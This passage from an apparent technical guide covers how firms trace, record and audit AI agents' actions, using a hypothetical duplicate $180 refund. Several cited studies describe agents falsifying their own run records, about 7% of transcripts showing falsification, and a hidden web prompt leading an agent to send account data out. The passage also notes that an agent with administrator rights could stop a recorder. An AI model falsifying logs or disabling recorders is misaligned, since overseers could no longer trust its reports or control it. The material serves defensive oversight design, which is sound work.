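2. The application calls the refund agent and includes both identifiers in the request.
3. The agent's tracing software starts a new span under the same trace identifier and records the application's span as its parent.
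4. When the agent calls the billing program, it sends the trace identifier again, with the identifier of its own current span. That span becomes the parent of the billing program's span.
5. Each program sends its finished spans to a central store, which uses the parent identifiers to assemble them into a tree.

The shape of the tree depends only on the parent identifiers, so it stays the same even if the spans arrive out of order or the programs' clocks disagree by a few seconds. From the tree, an investigator can see that the invoice reading and the refund came from the same agent run, which their separate tokens did not show.

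### One traceparent value

Programs normally pass these identifiers in a header named `traceparent`. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification from the main standards body for the web, defines the format. Suppose the support application sends the refund agent this value, taken from the specification's examples:

```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Part | Value | Meaning |
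|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c` | The whole task |
| Parent ID | `b7ad6b7169203331` | The caller's span, in this case the support application's |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its part; `00` would mean that it had not |

When the agent calls the billing program, it keeps the trace ID and replaces the parent ID with that of its own span:

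```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

If a request arrives with no header or a malformed one, the receiving program starts a new trace. The refund still goes through, so people may not notice that its trace is split in two.

The header does not name Dana, because W3C bans personal information from it. It also isn't evidence of permission, because any program can send any trace ID. W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching IDs to make monitoring data unusable. The firm should use trace IDs to find records and tokens to establish who had permission.

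The trace may also end when the task leaves the firm. W3C's tracing standard lets a service restart a trace for privacy reasons, so the payment company might process the refund under a new trace ID. If the billing program saves the payment company's reference number, the two companies can still match their records.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for agents

Spans that share a trace ID can still use different names for the same information. If one developer records the agent's name in `agent_name` and another uses `bot`, a search on either field will miss some of the agent's work. OpenTelemetry therefore publishes semantic conventions, which are standard names for common kinds of span and their fields.

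OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for invoking an agent. A companion span covers the execution of a tool, as the database company Greptime explains in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The main fields are:

| Span | Field | Value for the refund | When to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `invoke_agent` | Always |
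| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.provider.name` | The model's supplier | Always |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `.id` and `.version` | The refund agent and its version | When available or applicable |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.request.model` | The model requested | When available |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Dana's chat with the agent | When available |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | The full text | Only by choice |
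| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `create_refund` | Always, as part of the span's name |
| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `.result` | $180, the invoice number and the outcome | Only if privacy policy permits |

As of April 2026, the `invoke_agent` table had no field for the person on whose behalf the agent acts, so a trace could follow the conventions and still not show who had asked for the refund. The agent's ID identifies the agent, and the conversation ID can be linked to Dana only if the chat application recorded whose conversation it was.

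A developer can add a custom field to the traces. A delegation identifier would probably be a better value for it than Dana's name, because many engineers may have access to the traces. The audit trail, which fewer people can access, can record which person and task the identifier refers to.

The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development", so names and structures may still change. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. A firm should therefore check whether its version now has a field for the person.

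One firm can also have different versions of the same tracing conventions in use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* advises developers of older tracing software not to switch versions by default, so that existing searches keep working. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. If the refund agent uses the old name and the invoice reader uses the new one, a search for all calls to one supplier has to include both names. Wang recommends treating the set of fields as a versioned interface and testing it against the software that will read it.

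### Why prompts and outputs are optional

The text that goes into and out of a model is often the most useful evidence of why an agent did something, but OpenTelemetry warns that this text is likely to contain personal data.

Greptime describes three ways the conventions allow firms to handle content. The default is to record none. A firm can also put the text in the spans, but spans have size limits and everyone with access to the traces can then see it. The third option is to store the text separately, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and put only a reference to it in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this option for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry.

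Leaving content out can also remove useful details, because recording tool arguments is optional too. Without them, the trace of the first refund would show that the agent had called `create_refund`, but not for how much or for which invoice. The billing program can record the amount and invoice number in the audit trail.

### What the July 2026 MCP release changed

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP version dated 28 July 2026 affects tracing in several ways, which the MCP project described in its release candidate announcement.

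Every MCP request can include a `_meta` section for extra information. The new version standardizes the names of the trace fields in that section: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for data specific to one tracing product, and `baggage` for other values developers want to pass along. Some software already sent trace context this way. Greptime explains that without trace context, the agent's spans and the MCP server's spans form separate traces. If the software on both sides supports these fields, the billing server's span can appear directly under the agent's tool call.

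The project also deprecated MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry. This should make records easier to join, because an OpenTelemetry log entry can include the trace ID. A server running on the same computer as the application can write to standard error instead of using OpenTelemetry. The old feature will keep working for at least a year.

Removing protocol sessions could make joining records harder at first. Previously, a server could issue a session ID when an application connected, and every later request included it. An investigator could search for that ID to find all the calls from one connection, and OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions have a field for it, `mcp.session.id`. Requests no longer include a session ID, so any report that groups calls by session will stop working.

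The trace ID can replace the session ID for work that fits in one trace. For a complaint that takes two days and several traces, the firm needs an identifier from its own business, such as the complaint number. This is arguably better than a session ID, because one MCP session could include work on several complaints.

The Model Context Protocol project suggests explicit handles for servers that need to connect one call to the next. A shopping server might issue a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The billing server could issue a `refund_id` in the same way. But tool arguments are optional in traces, so the handle might be missing from the record that used to contain the session ID. The server should copy the handle into a separate field in that record, and check that the handle belongs to the right customer in case the model passes the wrong one.

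Another change is that when a server needs an answer from the user during a call, it now returns a request for input, and the application sends the original call again with the answer. If the billing server required Dana to confirm the $180 refund, its log would contain two calls to `create_refund` for one payment, and anyone counting those calls could overcount refunds. The log should therefore distinguish calls that returned a request for input from calls that issued a refund.

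### The $180 case as a span tree

Suppose the firm has connected all its programs, and the nightly job made the second payment. The two traces would look roughly like this:

```
TRACE 1, started by Dana's instruction

support-app: Dana submits complaint
└── invoke_agent refund-agent
    ├── chat                           (model chooses to read invoice)
    ├── invoke_agent invoice-reader
    │   ├── chat
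    │   └── execute_tool read_invoice
    │       └── invoice-store: return invoice
    ├── chat                           (model proposes $180 refund)
    ├── support-app: Dana clicks Approve
    └── execute_tool create_refund
        └── billing-program: refund $180      15:14   [span P]

TRACE 2, started by the scheduler

retry-job: nightly run                        23:30
└── resubmit payment                  ──link──> trace 1, span P
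    └── billing-program: refund $180
```

The support application has to create a span for each of Dana's clicks that records the login and the time, because tracing doesn't capture clicks automatically. W3C defines a trace that begins with a button press as representing the calls between the services that handle the request.

The scheduler starts the nightly job without any incoming request, so there is no `traceparent` to continue. OpenTelemetry provides span links for such cases. A link points from one span to another, even in a different trace, without making either one the other's parent.

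The job can create the link only if it has the trace ID and span ID of the span it should point to. The billing program therefore has to save both IDs with the payment in the retry queue when the first payment appears to fail. If the queue holds only the amount and the account number, the job can't create the link, and the investigator has to go back to comparing times and amounts.

Links keep the nightly run in one trace and still connect each payment to its origin. If the job instead continued each payment's original trace, a run that resubmitted 40 payments would be scattered over 40 traces, and an engineer would have to collect them to find out why the whole run went wrong.

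The tree also helps test the other explanations for the double payment. If the agent had sent its request twice, trace 1 would probably contain two `create_refund` spans. A refund by another clerk would have its own trace, beginning with that clerk's click. If the billing program had paid and then reported an error, span P would show an error while the payment company's record showed a completed refund. This could have happened in addition to the resubmission, and would explain why the payment was in the retry queue.

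### Where traces break

The retry queue illustrates a common problem. W3C's specification covers web requests, in which one program calls another directly. With a queue, a program leaves a message that another may read hours later, so the sender has to store the trace context in the message and the reader has to look for it there. Other protocols have their own formats for this, and some are less mature. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) described its newer messaging conventions as still experimental.

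Old software breaks the trace in a different way. A billing program written before `traceparent` existed will probably ignore the header and leave it out of its own requests, so whatever it calls next will start a new trace. Changing the program may be risky, or impossible if nobody has the source code.

One remedy uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they can observe other software without changing it. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool that uses eBPF to collect traces and metrics from running Linux applications. The tool could show that the old billing program had received a request and called the payment company. But it couldn't add an approval reference that the program never had, and it wouldn't help with software that doesn't run on Linux.

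New software can lack tracing too. Adding tracing to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

Agents that operate screens are harder to trace. If the billing program has no tool interface, an agent may open its web page, read the form and click "Refund" as a person would. The agent's trace may have a span for each click, but the billing program receives ordinary browser requests, usually without the agent's trace ID. The firm can try to match clicks to refunds by time and invoice number. Giving the agent its own login would at least show which requests came from it.

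People watching the system may not notice a break. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Every service can be available, with few errors, while a transfer between two of them silently drops events. Comparing the day's traces with the payment company's total would reveal any missing refunds.

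Even complete records may not divide neatly into tasks. *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings* (Bosch, 2026) audited 41,495 transcript files from one deployment of coding agents over twelve weeks. Of the 87 files that spanned more than eight hours, 46 fell below eight hours once the longest gap between events was removed. Treating a file's duration as the time spent on a task would have counted a lot of idle time as work. The same could happen if Dana's agent waited overnight for the customer to reply. Recording the complaint number on every trace would let the firm find all the work on a complaint, however the tracing software had divided it.

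### Sampling and the audit trail

Agents produce a lot of telemetry. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's output as a "wall of text" that is expensive to store. Many firms therefore sample, keeping only some traces.

The simplest method is to choose traces at random. If the firm keeps 10% of its traces, it will lose the traces of nine in ten incidents that fit in a single trace. The double refund spans two traces, and if the firm samples them independently, it has only a 1% chance of keeping both and an 81% chance of keeping neither.

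Sampling each program separately is even worse. If five programs each independently kept their spans for a random 10% of tasks, all five parts would survive for about one task in 100,000. The last part of `traceparent` helps prevent this by indicating whether the caller probably recorded the request, so that later programs can do the same.

A firm can also wait until a request finishes and keep its trace only if the request was slow or ended in an error. This would probably preserve the first refund's trace if the refund had appeared to fail. But the second payment succeeded at normal speed, so the firm would lose the trace of the payment it most needed to explain.

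The audit trail therefore has to be separate from sampled telemetry. The billing program should write an audit event for every refund, whether or not the firm keeps the trace. Even if all 400 of the firm's daily complaints ended in a refund, the program would write only 400 audit events, compared with 12,000 tool calls. Each event should include the trace ID, which can still link it to other logs after the trace is gone.

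The audit trail also shouldn't depend on the sampling flag. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, partly because a caller may be faulty or malicious. If the billing program wrote audit events only when the flag was `01`, any agent or program could keep its request out of the audit trail by sending `00`.

### Recording from the operating system

All the spans so far come from software that a developer has set up to record its own activity. A tool call that runs a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) can start other programs that never appear in the agent's trace. A recorder in the operating system can provide a second record of what the agent did on that machine.

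*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to read an agent's exchanges with the model just before encryption and just after decryption. It also records when the agent or its descendant processes start programs, open files or make network connections. To match these actions to the model's replies, it checks whether the agent started the program that acted, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether the same file names, addresses or commands appear in both the action and the reply.

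In one test of AgentSight, an agent had instructions to build a software project. The project's documentation led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made it send a file of account information to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence, and its matching reduced 521 raw events to 37. A second language model then judged that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. The test used a single constructed attack, so it doesn't establish how often the method would miss a real attack or raise a false alarm.

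The same method could help with the refund. The agent's trace might contain one `create_refund` call even though the network software sent the request again after a timeout. A recorder below the agent's framework might capture both attempts.

But AgentSight follows only the agent and the programs it starts, so it does not cover the nightly job. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by attaching a label to the files and network connections that an agent uses. A program that later opens one of those files receives the label, even if the agent has stopped running.

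In the main test of AgentLoupe, an agent wrote a malicious script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a network connection. AgentLoupe traced that connection back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. For each new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe starts a new label and records a reference to the old one, much as a span link joins two traces.

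AgentLoupe might therefore connect the nightly job to Dana's agent if the retry queue were a file on the same machine. But it labels whole files, so if the queue file held 40 payments, the label probably wouldn't show which came from Dana's task. Saving the trace context with each payment is more precise, so system-level recording is most useful where nobody has set up ordinary tracing. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones.

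Both groups measured how much longer tasks took with recording switched on, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the test agent:

| Task | AgentSight, tested by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, tested by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarising a code project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

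Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times, and Bao and colleagues only five. An agent's running time also varies between runs. Still, the results suggest that the delay is modest for coding work, and most firms could probably accept a similar one in handling a complaint.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. Both recorders capture the text of prompts and replies, so a firm that had left this text out of its traces would still collect it through the recorders, and would need the same restrictions on access.

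Zheng and colleagues say the boundaries where they record are tamper-proof, which is too strong. An agent with only an ordinary user's permissions can't easily interfere with the kernel, but one with administrator rights might be able to stop the recorder or delete its files. The records are much more useful as a second source of evidence if the agent lacks those rights and the recorder sends them off the machine as soon as it writes them.

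## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

Suppose the billing log at Dana's firm contains a full entry for each $180 payment, and the entry for the second names the nightly job. The developer who wrote the job could have edited the log that night. The firm can't rely on the entry in a dispute until it can show that nobody changed it.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on a four-step scale. Suppose the developer wants to shift the blame by replacing `retry-job` with `refund-agent` in the entry for the second payment:

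| Level | What protects the log | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing | Edit the entry without leaving a sign |
| 1: append-only | The storage accepts new entries but doesn't let users delete or reorder old ones | Get around the storage controls with an administrator's account |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry is mathematically tied to the one before it | Edit the entry and recalculate everything after it |
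| 3: signed | The recorder signs entries, or batches of them, with a secret key | Rewrite the log only with access to the key |

The ranking is only a rough guide. An append-only store run by another department may protect the entry better than a hash chain that the agent's own software calculates, because that software could recalculate the chain after the entry was changed.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Operating systems protect their logs much more carefully, for instance with files that accept only additions.

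A firm also can't protect a log from changes that have already been made. If it signs the log the morning after the double payment, the signature can reveal changes made after that, but not any made overnight.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data of any length. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing a single character produces a very different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses essentially this formula:

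hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The program writes every entry in a fixed format so a stray space can't change the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

The table shows four entries from the billing log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The last column gives the hashes an auditor would calculate after the developer changed entry 3.

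| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `15:13 dana approves $180 refund` | `7a1c` | `7a1c` |
| 2 | `15:14 refund $180 by refund-agent for dana` | `e05b` | `e05b` |
| 3 | `23:30 refund $180 by retry-job` | `41d9` | `c3f2` |
| 4 | `23:31 refund $45 by retry-job` | `9b66` | `08ae` |

The stored and recalculated hashes differ from entry 3 onwards, so the auditor knows the problem starts there. The developer could replace `41d9` with `c3f2`, but entry 4 would still not match, because its stored hash depends on `41d9`. To hide the change, the developer would have to recalculate every later hash too. A program could do that quickly, since the formula is public.

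Signatures make records harder to alter undetected. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The developer could still recalculate the hashes but couldn't sign them again without the private key. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a design for recording commands among agents and robots, assumes that nobody steals a key. That would be a poor assumption if the firm kept its key on the agent's machine, so a separate signing service is safer.

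Keeping these records adds little delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, Aegis, the program that checks agents' tool calls and keeps signed, chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the policy check. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to reply.

### Proving that one entry is in a log of a million

Suppose the payment company wants proof that the entry for the second payment is in the firm's log, which has a million entries. With a hash chain, the firm would have to hand over every later entry as well, including other customers' refunds.

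A Merkle tree avoids this. A program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries the tree looks like this:

```
             root
           /      \
        h12        h34
       /   \      /   \
      h1   h2    h3   h4
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm supplies the entry along with h4 and h12. The payment company hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h34 with h12 to get the root. If this root matches the one the company already holds, the entry is in the log.

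Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for the million-entry log is 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree of this kind, designed for logs kept by a party nobody trusts. Auditors ask that party to prove that particular entries are still in the log and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), an internet specification for public logs of website certificates, also uses Merkle trees to prove that a newer log contains everything in an older one, though the proofs in both systems are useful only if someone asks for them.

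The proofs also cover only the entries that the firm returns. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that an operator who returns 10 matching entries when 20 exist will pass every check on those 10. If the payment company asked for all refunds to this customer, Dana's firm could send the first refund with a valid proof and leave out the second. The payment company could search a full copy of the log, but it would see other customers' entries. Alternatively, the firm could send its entries to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide a payment.

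### Anchoring the log outside the firm

If someone deletes entries 3 and 4, the first two still form a valid chain. Shaw gives the example of an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still passes every check, and it contains no record of the refund.

Shaw then reproduced this kind of loss by setting a database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, and crashing it in five test runs. The database lost seven decisions that programs had already received, at least one in every run, yet all the chains still verified. When it saved each entry before confirming it, it lost nothing in five crashes.

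The remedy for a shortened chain is anchoring, which means giving the latest root or hash to someone outside the firm. If the payment company receives the root of the four-entry log at midnight, the firm can't later present a two-entry log as complete, or rewrite all four entries, without a mismatch with the root the payment company holds.

*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a test of these layers in which researchers tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed changes to the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. Adding Merkle trees made those changes detectable too. Neither method could detect a fork, where an operator shows different people different versions of a log, because each version is valid by itself. Comparing the logs with anchored roots revealed the fork at all ten positions.

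*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to put an anchor, including time-stamping services, public logs and OpenTimestamps, which links a hash to a blockchain. A log inside the firm's own systems would not be enough, because outsiders would still have to trust the firm.

A blockchain is most useful when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. Dana's firm and its payment company could instead name a time-stamping service in their contract. In Du and Chen's design, the operator, vendors, insurer and regulator all hold the same root, so none of them can rewrite the record alone.

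### Records that are wrong from the start

An intact hash chain can still contain false records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the coding agent Aider write false records of its own runs and protect them with a hash chain. In 14 runs, Aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the chain's verification.

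Gaps also occur without sabotage. The widely used SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records across all the agents tested would mislead a reader. Nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

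Reading records more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one language model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed recording system, keeps a separate count for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. If the log goes from tool call 17 to tool call 19, an auditor knows call 18 is missing. But a call that never reaches the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap.

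### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

The recorder has to be a separate program that the agent can't control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research staff into misbehaviour by OpenAI agents, found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

Few agent frameworks offer this separation. Dai and colleagues audited 16, and in all of them only the software running the agent wrote the agent's record. They kept a second log outside that software, which captured the agent's exchanges with the model and the programs it ran. By comparing the two, they could identify events missing from the agent's record and entries in it that were invented.

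In the strictest test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records, which is far better than any reader managed. But the agents were doing coding tasks in a sandbox that the researchers controlled. A firm has more routes to cover, including scheduled jobs that run without the agent.

Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends giving the agent's software a credential that lets it add log entries but not read, change or delete them. The agent could still add a false entry, so the evidence of a payment should come from the billing program. Whoever maintains the agent or the nightly job should not also administer the log.

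It also matters whether a system records a decision before or after sending it. In the system Shaw tested, the program that decides whether an agent may act saves each decision before it replies. Shaw ran it 70 times, mostly with deliberate faults such as crashes and full disks, and sent 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client had exactly one record. But 287 requests got no answer even though the system had recorded a decision, so an entry allowing a refund is not proof that the refund happened.

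### How much storage the records need

A large firm might record 2 million events a day at 4 kilobytes each, or 8 gigabytes a day. Over 180 days, roughly the minimum retention period in the EU AI Act, that is 1.44 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of it would cost about $29 a month. Dana's firm, which makes 12,000 tool calls a day, would need less than 9 gigabytes for the same period.

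The size of each event affects storage more than hashing does. A 32-byte hash for each of the 2 million daily events adds only 64 megabytes a day. An agent's prompts can contain whole documents, and if events averaged 100 kilobytes, 180 days of them would take up 36 terabytes. The firm can reduce this by storing each document once and putting only its hash and location in later entries.

Anchoring can cost more than storage if the firm does it very often. *Agent Flight Recorder* puts the cost of 1,000 anchors at about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The large firm would pay about $46 a day on the cheap network if it anchored once every 100 events. Anchoring once an hour would cost about six cents a day, but someone could then rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next anchor.

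Writing speed may be a tighter limit than either. In Shaw's tests, saving every decision before replying took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. The system could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation, but only 19.4 in the slowest of five repetitions. Two million events a day average 23 per second, with higher peaks because work comes in bursts. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, so a firm would have to measure its own system.

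### What the model provider keeps

The model provider may also have a copy of what the agent sent and received. Darinor gives the default retention period for OpenAI's API as 30 days, or none for customers on zero-retention terms. If the customer's bank questions the second payment after six weeks, the provider's copy will probably be gone.

Even a permanent copy would cover only part of the case:

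| Evidence | What the provider may have | What Dana's firm must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | A copy, for a limited time | Its own copy, if it may need one later |
| The refund request | The request as the model wrote it | The request as the billing program received it |
| Dana's approval | Only what the agent passes to the model | The approval and exactly what it covered |
| The first payment | Only the result that the agent passes to the model | The billing program's entry |
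| The second payment | Nothing, because the nightly job uses no model | The entries from the job and the billing program |

The provider's copy is still a useful check while it exists, because the agent's software doesn't write it. Dai and colleagues found that it matched their outside log exactly on one set of runs. Zero retention protects customers' privacy, but it removes this check and leaves the firm with the only copy.

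When storage is limited, Darinor suggests hashing every prompt and keeping full copies of the parts that are hardest to reconstruct, such as retrieved documents and the agent's memory.

### Personal data in a permanent record

A log that resists deletion can conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. The law makes exceptions, such as for data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If the customer asked for erasure, Dana's firm could probably keep its accounting entries for both payments, but it would find it harder to justify keeping the full text of the invoice in an agent's log.

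If that text were part of entry 2, deleting it would break the chain at that point. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it.

The usual answer is to keep personal data out of the chain. The entry would contain a random customer code, the amount and a hash of the invoice, while the invoice would be stored separately and encrypted. To erase the invoice, the firm destroys the encryption key, which also makes backup copies unreadable, provided nobody has kept a copy of the key. The chain stays valid because the entry hasn't changed.

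*Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key, so an auditor looking into three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those events. The program calculates the event keys from a key for the whole batch, and the batch key from a master secret.

This makes erasure harder. Destroying an event's key does not erase the event while the firm has the batch key, because the program can use the batch key to calculate the event's key again. The program can also recalculate a destroyed batch key while the master secret exists. A firm that expects deletion requests would do better to give each customer a separate random key.

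The hash that remains can also reveal the original data if that data has few possible values. For example, anyone can recover the last four digits of a card number by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and seeing which one matches. The firm can prevent this by hashing the encrypted version instead, or by adding a random value to the data before hashing and destroying that value along with the key.

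It is unsettled whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. Someone who has seen the customer's bank statement might be able to identify the customer from a time and an amount of $180. The firm should therefore limit how long it keeps the entries as well as the invoices. It could start a new chain every month and delete each chain in full when its retention period ends.

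A second, independent record duplicates some of this data. Zhao recommends that this record contain only the fields needed to reach a verdict and have its own limits on access and retention. To confirm the double payment, the billing program's record needs the amount, time, payee code and sending program, but not the text of the complaint.

### Who may read the log

Hash chains and signatures can reveal changes to a log, but not that somebody has read or copied it. The log at Dana's firm would be worth stealing because it shows which customers complained, what they were paid and how each clerk handled their cases. A manager could also use it to monitor staff, which is not why the firm collected it.

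The firm therefore needs to restrict who can read the log as carefully as who can write to it. An investigator working on the double payment should be able to open the entries for that complaint but not search every customer's history. If one person administers the log and another holds the encryption keys, neither can read the stored invoices alone. The firm should also record each search in a separate log that the person searching can't edit.

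## Enforcing policy before an action takes effect

To stop the second $180 payment, Dana's firm needed an enforcement point, where software checks a proposed action against policy and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Even a log that nobody could alter would not have prevented the payment.

Suppose the firm now writes version 2 of its refund rule. A person must still approve any refund above $100, but each approval covers only one attempt to pay. A resubmission needs a new approval unless the payment company confirms that the first attempt failed. With this rule in force, an enforcement point would have handled the requests like this:

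| What the check looks at | Agent's request, 3:12 p.m. | Agent's request after approval, 3:14 p.m. | Nightly job's request, 11:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | `refund-agent` | `refund-agent` | `retry-job` |
| For what | $180 on this invoice | $180 on this invoice | $180 on this invoice |
| On whose authority | Dana's | Dana's | The firm's, with no person asking |
| Under which rule | Refund rule, version 2 | Refund rule, version 2 | Refund rule, version 2 |
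| Approval | None yet | Dana's, unused | Dana's, already used |
| Result | Hold | Allow | Hold |

The nightly job's request would have waited until someone looked at it in the morning. If the first payment really had failed, the customer would have got the money a day late.

The enforcement point should save all these details with its decision, including the version of the rule. Version 1, which was in force on the night of the double payment, did not mention resubmissions. An auditor who checked that night's log against version 2 would wrongly conclude that the job had broken the rule in force at the time.

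### Writing the rule in a policy language

A policy language lets a firm write its rules separately from the programs they govern. One example is Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. AWS uses it in Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, where a gateway checks each tool call before passing it on. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule for a refund tool. Adapted for Dana's firm, with amounts in whole dollars and a shortened gateway name, it would look like this:

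```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Billing___create_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 100 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

When the agent asks to refund $180, the caller, the tool and the gateway all match the conditions in this rule, but the amount is too high, so the rule does not permit the request. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the gateway refuses the refund. It would allow a refund of $90.

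It's easy to get such a rule slightly wrong. AWS's original example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A firm should test each rule just below, at and just above its limit. Testing matters even more if a model writes the rule, because the manager who described it may not be able to read the result. The service can convert a plain-language description into Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

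The rule above also can't take Dana's approval into account. AWS limits Cedar conditions in this gateway to the caller's identity, the tool and the details in the request. The agent could add `approved: true` to the request, but the gateway couldn't check whether Dana had approved anything.

Dogwood, a newer language that extends Cedar, can also use earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. A similar rule for refunds would be:

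```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Billing___create_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Support___approve_refund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.invoice: context.input.invoice,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The gateway keeps a history of the tool calls in each session. At 3:12 the history contains no approval for this invoice and amount, so the gateway refuses the refund. At 3:14 the gateway finds Dana's approval in the history and allows the refund. These languages can only permit or forbid a call, so the support application has to turn the refusal into a hold by asking Dana and then having the agent try again. The firm also needs a rule that lets clerks, but not the agent, call `approve_refund`, because otherwise the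 agent could approve its own refunds.

As written, the rule would let the agent use one approval repeatedly for an hour. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to make an approval good for a single use, but the approval counts as used only after the gateway has recorded a successful response. If the billing program paid the $180 and then reported an error, the gateway would record an error, Dana's approval would still be open, and the agent could send the same refund again. To enforce version 2 properly, the billing program has to refuse a second attempt until it has checked with the payment company.

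### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point and argue that the agent's instructions are not one at all. For Dana's firm, the practical options are these:

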